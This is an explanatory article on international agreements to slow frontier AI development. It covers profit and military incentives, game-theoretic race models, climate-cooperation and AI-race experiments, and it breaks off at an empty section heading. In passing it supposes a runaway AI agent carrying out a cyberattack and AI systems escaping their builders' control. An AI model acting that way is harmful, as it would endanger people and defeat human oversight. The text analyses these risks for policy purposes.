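# International agreement to reduce commercial and military pressure on AI development

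## How profit and military rivalry push AI development

An international agreement on AI development would commit states, and through them companies, to common rules about how fast or how far to develop artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how capable a model anyone may build. The case for one is that companies and states have reason to keep going even when their leaders would prefer more caution. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its competitors, and a state that slows down alone may end up weaker than a rival. The dispute centres on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few American companies build most of them, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

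### Training, inference and computing power

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The longest and most expensive stage of training is pretraining. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that a model acquires its basic abilities from a dataset during this stage. *Inference* means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or do a programming task.

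*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have tended to be better. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed these "scaling laws" among the basic dynamics of the field. Better training methods also make models more capable, which complicates regulation. A *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, is simple to specify, but as methods improve, a model trained below the threshold can come to match an older one trained above it. Chips are easier to count than methods, and analysts add up different kinds in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same total computing power.

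### Commercial pressure

A company's *commercial incentive* is the gain in revenue, market share or investment that it expects from building stronger AI sooner. Anthropic's accounts show how strong this incentive can be. The company listed its shares on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News called the largest such offering in history. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still called that poor growth in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the company's prospectus. He attributed it partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's recent models while a rival model from OpenAI impressed them, which suggests that even a few months of weaker models can slow a company's revenue growth.

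Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments nearer $800 billion. Spread evenly, the smaller figure comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would be about $67 billion a year, which would cover the payments but may not leave much for anything else. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, because its income depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed. It also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. On these numbers, Anthropic could afford a delay of some weeks but might not be able to afford years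 without growth.

Fear of losing outright also pushes AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its core plan is *recursive self-improvement*, which means using AI models to build more capable successors and so speed up further progress. He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

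Small leads intensify these pressures. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and for that reason he called Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model "very substantial". Google had released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

Scientists have shown restraint under such conditions before. In 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of new DNA techniques, and the meeting did much to keep research from getting ahead of safety. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* distinguishes scientific rivals, who may hold back, from commercial ones, who rarely do. It gives the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died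 as a result.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a strategy based on this, a "race to the top" in which recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a safety-minded company at the front pushes others to match its speed as well as copy its precautions, which is a bad trade if, as he thinks, the precautions are far from adequate.

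### Military pressure

A state's *military incentive* is the gain in security or power it expects from having stronger AI than its rivals. US President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected a slowdown, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the theory behind such remarks. It reports that many American policymakers treat the contest with China as zero-sum and suppose that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, will turn that lead into strategic gain. Anyone who believes this will see second place as close to defeat and think a good deal of risk worth taking to avoid it, while a delay matters much less to someone who expects advantages to be partial and short-lived.

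Secrecy makes it hard for armed forces to check whether their fears about a rival are justified. Each side hides its best systems, so the other's planners have to guess how capable those systems are, and cautious planners guess high. AI is also hard to judge from outside because the same general-purpose model can help a programmer find flaws in software or help an attacker exploit them, and the data centre running it looks much the same in either case.

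Armed forces also buy AI and press suppliers to meet their demands. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has been in dispute with Anthropic over what the company's models may be used for. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, the department alleges that the company will not provide its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei said in February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands, and Trump accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military. The dispute was unresolved when Anthropic filed to go public. One supplier's refusal does not end the military's demand, because the department can turn to others.

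Military advantage depends on more than having the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. It describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that accepts somewhat weaker models and aims to put them into drones, robots and missile targeting sooner. If that is right, a cap on frontier training would not restrict part of the military competition.

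### Why neither companies nor states slow down first

A collective action problem arises when everyone would do better if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. Game theorists have studied such races in formal models. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes two linked problems of this kind in The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. He argues that companies cannot slow down without losing ground to competitors, and that countries cannot restrain their companies without losing ground to other countries.

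Competition between companies and rivalry between governments reinforce each other. Companies that want a slowdown turn to government, since only law can bind their competitors, and some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. The US government refuses for fear of losing ground to China. Companies have made this argument themselves. Anthropic has described the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI as among the greatest threats to a good outcome, and the company's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the country that leads in AI will shape the century's global order. Governments also protect the AI industry because they regard it as a national asset. The US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and prefers to let its own companies regulate themselves.

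The chip controls that would make an AI slowdown feel safe in Washington also give Beijing a reason to distrust it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to come with tight controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that China cannot overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. Alberto quotes the reply of the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which treated the plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

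The United States may be able to slow AI development without waiting for China to do the same. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, in part because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, which leaves only a little room to slow down alone.

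### Kinds of commitment

The promises that governments and companies make to each other vary widely in how binding they are. The weakest is a *shared declaration*, in which states say what they believe or intend without taking on legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of frontier AI and resolved to cooperate on them.

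A *confidence-building measure* is a practical step that lowers mistrust without limiting anyone's capabilities. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the modern practice to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline, which their leaders used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The nearest equivalent for AI is the incident-reporting channel that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It would be useful if, for example, a runaway AI agent carried out a cyberattack that the victim might otherwise mistake for a deliberate act by the other state. The United Nations uses the term more broadly, and the catalogue in *Military confidence building measures*, from its disarmament office (UNODA),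 includes limits on troops and weapons.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise, often by companies, that no court will enforce. Six technology companies signed one at the White House on September 29, 2026, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Superintelligence* ordinarily means AI much more capable than humans at all or nearly all mental tasks, but since the day of the signing, US federal agencies have been under orders to use "super intelligence" for AI in general.

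Only a *legally binding instrument*, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, creates obligations in international law. It binds only the states that join it, not *non-parties*, and it affects companies only once their own governments pass laws or rules to implement it.

An agreement can include *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others keep it, without being legally binding. For example, European states accepted on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information under the Vienna Document of 1990, which is not a treaty. Puscas found that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, some governments insisted that confidence-building measures, a softer form of agreement, must not replace a treaty, while others regarded them as a goal in their own right.

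### What "global consensus" could mean

"Consensus" can mean at least three different things. One is unanimity, which gives an agreement great legitimacy but lets any single government veto it. Another is a broad majority, which is easier to reach and which a vote in the UN General Assembly can demonstrate. That majority could include well over a hundred countries that train no frontier models and still leave out the two that matter most. The third is agreement among the states able to build frontier AI, where a handful of governments could cover nearly all the relevant activity while most of humanity had no say. The word is used loosely enough that Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) applied it to a deal between two states.

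An agreement to weaken the pressures described above should start with the states that can already build the AI it would restrict, because competition among them drives the race. But as chips and methods spread, other states can gain the ability to build what the members have agreed not to.

### The main positions

The most restrictive proposal is a *halt*, a ban on training more capable general-purpose AI until the parties have met stated conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month halt in an open letter in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend and that the first failure would leave no chance to try again, so slowing the race would not change the outcome. A halt can include *relaxation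 conditions*, which loosen its limits once, for example, a method of control has passed agreed tests. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so much of the disagreement is about whether AI can be developed safely.

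*Pacing* means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei would start with *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors with access to a company much like an employee's, then seek coordination among democracies and finally with authoritarian states. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies also asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such plans trust the regulator too much and let the incumbents write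 the rules, Freedom Bunker reports.

Others would settle for *narrow safety rules* that do not limit the growth of AI capabilities. Reddy thinks crisis communication is the most feasible, followed by common methods for testing models and identity checks on users of the most dangerous cyber tools. Such rules would require little of companies. Astral Codex Ten argues that the burden of safety regulation is too small to decide the race with China. But identity checks do not work for models whose weights anyone can download, and none of these measures would slow a company that was moving too fast.

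Finally, some favor a policy of *staying ahead without limits*. They expect the leader to set the terms for everyone else and think slowing down would help its rival. Before the September summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House that week, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control".

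## What models of AI races predict

Game theory can help show when companies and states are right to fear slowing down alone. A modeller lists the players, their choices, and what each player would gain or lose from every combination of choices, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, because nobody has data on a completed race to superintelligence. The models can still show how the best choice changes when, for example, the prize shrinks or the risk grows.

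### A race between two developers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can work carefully or fast. The risk of a disaster, which leaves both with nothing, is 5% if both are careful, 25% if one is fast and 40% if both are fast. If there is no disaster, a developer that is fast alone wins 90% of the time, and two developers working the same way each win half the time. Two careful developers therefore each expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100, or 47.5. In the table, the first developer's expected payoff comes first.

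| | Second is careful | Second is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First is careful | 47.5, 47.5 | 7.5, 67.5 |
| First is fast | 67.5, 7.5 | 30, 30 |

A developer does better by going fast whatever the other does, getting 67.5 rather than 47.5 if the other is careful, and 30 rather than 7.5 if the other is fast. So both go fast and get 30 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds the same structure in the popular argument that someone worse will build the technology if "we" do not, then disputes that argument.

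Suppose the two agree beforehand that the winner will keep 60 and the loser will get 40. Going fast against a careful rival now yields 43.5, less than the 47.5 from mutual care. Staying careful against a fast rival yields 31.5, slightly more than the 30 from going fast too. Each side therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does, without any inspectors or fines. The margin is small, though. If the winner keeps more than 62.5, going fast becomes the better response to a fast rival, and above about 66.7 it is also the better response to a careful one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies a formal race model to one such promise to share very large profits.

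Without a split, the developers can penalize speed instead. Suppose a fast developer pays a penalty *P* with probability *q*. Two careful developers will stay careful if *qP* exceeds 20, which is what either would gain by speeding up alone. The penalty must therefore exceed 40 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 200 if they catch only a tenth. A developer may be unable to pay a penalty above 200, which is twice the whole prize.

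The game also changes if a disaster not only wipes out the prize but lowers each side's payoff by a further 100 to 150. A developer then does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to go fast if its rival goes fast. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or trust dilemma. Both sides prefer the outcome in which both are careful, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. With a further loss of 120, care is the better choice if a developer thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to be careful. With a loss of 140, the threshold falls to 16%, and above 150 care is better even if the rival is certain to go fast.

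Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the general version of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. A company is more likely to cooperate on safety if it trusts the others to do so, if cooperation brings everyone more, if it loses less by cooperating alone, if it gains less by exploiting others' restraint, and if a failure to cooperate would hurt everyone more. The 60/40 split changes two of these conditions. It raises the payoff for the only careful developer from 7.5 to 31.5 and lowers the payoff for the only fast one from 67.5 to 43.5.

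Askell and her co-authors also ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe medicines expensive to sell. These forces are weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competing repeatedly should discourage companies from cheating, since their rivals can retaliate later. But Askell and her co-authors note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with less time to build trust or retaliate. The recursive self-improvement that Anthropic describes to its investors would tend to have this effect.

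### More rivals, more hostility, more information

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

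A team that slightly reduces its safety has a slightly better chance of winning but a slightly higher risk of disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1 (full safety). Below full safety, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the winner's safety. The next table gives the probability of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ set to 2, so that the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

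| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Models of AI races predict that more rivals and more hostility between them raise the risk. Less obviously, risk also tends to rise when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a large field rarely has a weak winner. When skill and hostility both matter little, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

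This seems to weaken the case for an international agreement, since inspections produce this kind of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than a firm's capability grows at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

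The outcome then depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of what happens is not. Between these two thresholds, the firms may race or pace. In one example, *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but if the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The leader therefore races, for a gain of about 1.5%.

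In this model, information about a rival makes restraint possible. Each firm paces because it expects that if it races, the other will too. If firms can hide their best models for a while before releasing them, one that races secretly can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay makes pacing unsustainable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten that delay.

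The two results are compatible. The teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond if a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response deters rivals from doing so. Publishing who is ahead could therefore do harm under a treaty if the parties had not first agreed how to respond to violations.

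### How much a common rule would achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition shortens an AI "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of computing power that each company could spend on making models more capable, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

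Companies in this model race because they compete for the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share is smaller if it is removed second. The share averages 65% over the two orders, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

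Gan also models several weaker measures. One company adopting the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals slow only partway. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. Audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 may make development safer, but they do not slow the race, because companies still gain as much from speeding up. If all companies published every advance immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals read them too.

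The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them choose that half. This partly builds in a large role for the contest. If takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make them do so. The gap between a rule for everyone and a pledge by one company is more believable, because such a pledge leaves rivals free to continue racing.

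### When regulation does harm

Slowing a race is not always an improvement. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate a best strategy. In the paper's model, developers collect a small benefit each round and a large prize at the end of the race. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s* but risk losing everything they have earned in a setback. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

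When the prize is close, the effect of regulation depends on how likely unsafe developers are to suffer a setback. If every developer ignores safety, they all finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback, so the group does better with safety once the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Safe behaviour spreads without regulation only above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If ignoring safety makes developers 50% faster, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps in the "dilemma zone" between them, where safety would be better for the group but unsafe behaviour spreads. It is unnecessary above 78%, and Han and colleagues find that below 33% it does harm by holding back useful innovation.

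If the prize is far off, the everyday benefits matter more and safe strategies tend to win. Regulators can then err by demanding too much caution. When the risk is low, encouraging developers to take more chances leads to better outcomes in the model. Having more than two competitors enlarges the dilemma zone whether the prize is near or far off.

Applied directly to frontier AI, the model would imply that a 15% chance of disaster calls for no regulation, at least if cutting corners made developers 50% faster. This is because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. Developers lose only their winnings in a setback, and "social welfare" is their average benefit. Han and his co-authors also extend the model to setbacks that competitors share, and their results for a short race still hold, but even this version leaves out deaths among people outside the race. Their warning about overregulation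 therefore applies to products whose failures mainly hurt the maker.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

States may face stronger pressure to race than companies do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses for safety therefore becomes less secure whenever its rival continues, so both states race and keep safety work to a minimum. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because the formula has no term for disaster. The paper omits one on the grounds that defeat by a rival looks immediate and loss of control looks distant. That may well describe how some governments think, but it does not show that they are right. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that they are wrong, because racing adds to the danger, makes opponents more likely to race too,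 and may bring less than its supporters expect.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is fairly low uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

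When one state is ahead, it may be willing to pause while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a slim chance of overtaking. Human players in a laboratory race also took more risks when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). So an agreement that suits the leader may need to offer the state behind something extra.

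Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because governments and the public have grown more afraid of losing control of AI. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is weak because founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead in AI, and Trump has since rejected a slowdown. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

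RAND, an American research organisation, has published models of the same problem. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes what states earn during the race and their beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) shows that adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

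*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest case that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that three dangers follow from them.

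The first risk of a race is war. A state that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the work is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict limited. It would hold off if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself, but in the last case the rival could not be sure of winning. The second risk is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it, and a sudden advantage requires very fast progress, which in theory is when control is hardest to keep. The third risk is that, even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government, so winning could end the democracy that a state had raced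 to protect.

If all this is right, each state prefers mutual restraint to victory. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each when both states hold back and 1 each when both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would cheat whenever it could get away with it, so verification would have to be much stricter.

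### Where the assumptions matter most

Most of these models have a finish line and one winner. Askell and her co-authors point out that companies entering a market later often do better than the pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research. China's "fast follow" strategy assumes that this will hold for AI. They also note that AI may be a race without an end, in which firms compete to stay ahead. If the benefits spread to the losers anyway, the world already resembles the 60/40 version of the example, and racing is less tempting than its advocates suppose. But a loser that can build superintelligence a year later can still cause a disaster, however careful the winner was.

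The models also treat each state as a single actor. Roussel and his co-authors mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which can lead a governing party to give more weight to a short-term gain than to a long-term danger to the country. Concentrated power is a more serious problem for this assumption. Katzke and Futerman count it as a downside of winning, which it is for the public, but the officials or executives who would hold that power might see it as a reason to race.

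The self-defeating-race argument is weakest where it relies on beliefs about risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington regards a Chinese superintelligence as at least as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. A credible agreement could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, but a leader who puts the risk of losing control at 1% would need far stronger assurance. In the illustrative game, if a developer believes that all three disaster risks are a tenth of the stated figures, its loss from a disaster must exceed 1,900, rather than the original 100, for care to be its best response to a careful rival.

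Both developers may go fast even if only one is sceptical of the danger. Suppose one expects that in a disaster it would lose 120 on top of the prize, and the other expects to lose only the prize. The sceptic goes fast whatever its rival does. The worried developer would stay careful beside a careful rival. Against a fast one, it expects to lose 22.5 by being careful and 18 by being fast, so it goes fast too. Such sceptics exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Building trust would not help the worried developer, because it has already judged its rival correctly. Unless new evidence of danger changed the sceptic's mind, an agreement would have to offer it a share of the prize or threaten a penalty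 it believed in.

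## What experiments, simulated crises and surveys show

Race models are built on assumptions about how players decide. Economists can also pay people to play similar games and see what they do, although the sums are small and the players' decisions don't affect any country. Some of the most relevant experiments come from research on climate change, where countries must share the cost of avoiding a disaster without knowing exactly what would trigger it.

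### Cooperation when nobody knows the danger point

In climate cooperation experiments, each member of a group can keep some money or put it into a common fund that stands for cutting emissions. If the fund falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a heavy loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared games with known and uncertain thresholds. When players knew the threshold, fear of missing it made cooperation very likely. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce it. Other experiments have had the same result, according to the review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups facing an uncertain threshold almost always ended in disaster, though they still cooperated more than groups with no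 threshold.

An invented example shows why. Ten players have €20 each, and each will lose €15 unless the group raises €50. If the other nine give €5 each, the tenth can either pay €5 or lose €15, and so does better to pay. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything between €0 and €100. Each euro given lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the giver. Each player therefore does best to give nothing, which makes the loss certain, even though the group would do best to raise the full €100.

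A little uncertainty about the threshold would not prevent cooperation. If the players know that it is between €45 and €55, each euro within that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.50 to the giver, so an agreement to raise €55 can hold. Once the range is wider than €15, each euro returns less than €1 to the giver and the agreement fails. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it. Research that narrows down the danger point may therefore do little for cooperation until the uncertainty falls below some level, and then help a great deal.

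Cooperation is also easier with fewer players. If two players bore the same total loss of €150, each would stand to lose €75, and cooperation could hold with a range of up to €75, instead of €15 with ten players. A deal between the United States and China could therefore hold despite more doubt about the danger than one that depended on ten equal powers.

For AI, the danger point might be the level of capability at which people lose control of a system. Nobody knows where that level is, there are no agreed odds for it, and some researchers doubt that it exists. Experiments suggest that cooperation suffers most when players don't even know the odds, though groups do better if some members commit early and the burden is shared fairly.

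Unlike laboratory players, states can inspect and punish each other, which should help them cooperate. But someone who gives nothing in the climate game only saves money, while a country that breaks an AI agreement might also win the race. Negotiators could replace the unknown danger point with a visible line, such as a compute threshold. Crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, though, so the parties would have to punish violations themselves.

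### A laboratory AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested behaviour in a race directly. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

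The table shows what players could expect from a nine-round race, the average length, if each made the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones, and nobody gains by being unsafe against a safe rival, which makes these assurance games. Participants still often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

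Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The failure of the first is less surprising because, as the table shows, both versions give players the same kind of game.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When two players were level and one had played safe, an unsafe move by the other nearly doubled the odds that the safe player would switch to unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both had played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first move. Players who had just made an unsafe choice did not become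 more careful as their lead grew.

The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions failed, and they warn against treating them as cause and effect. The game also left out shared danger, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. If the result about rivals holds up, it lends some support to Fudenberg and Koh's argument that companies can pace themselves as long as each can see what the other is doing. It would also mean that one visible violation could set off others.

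### Simulated crises

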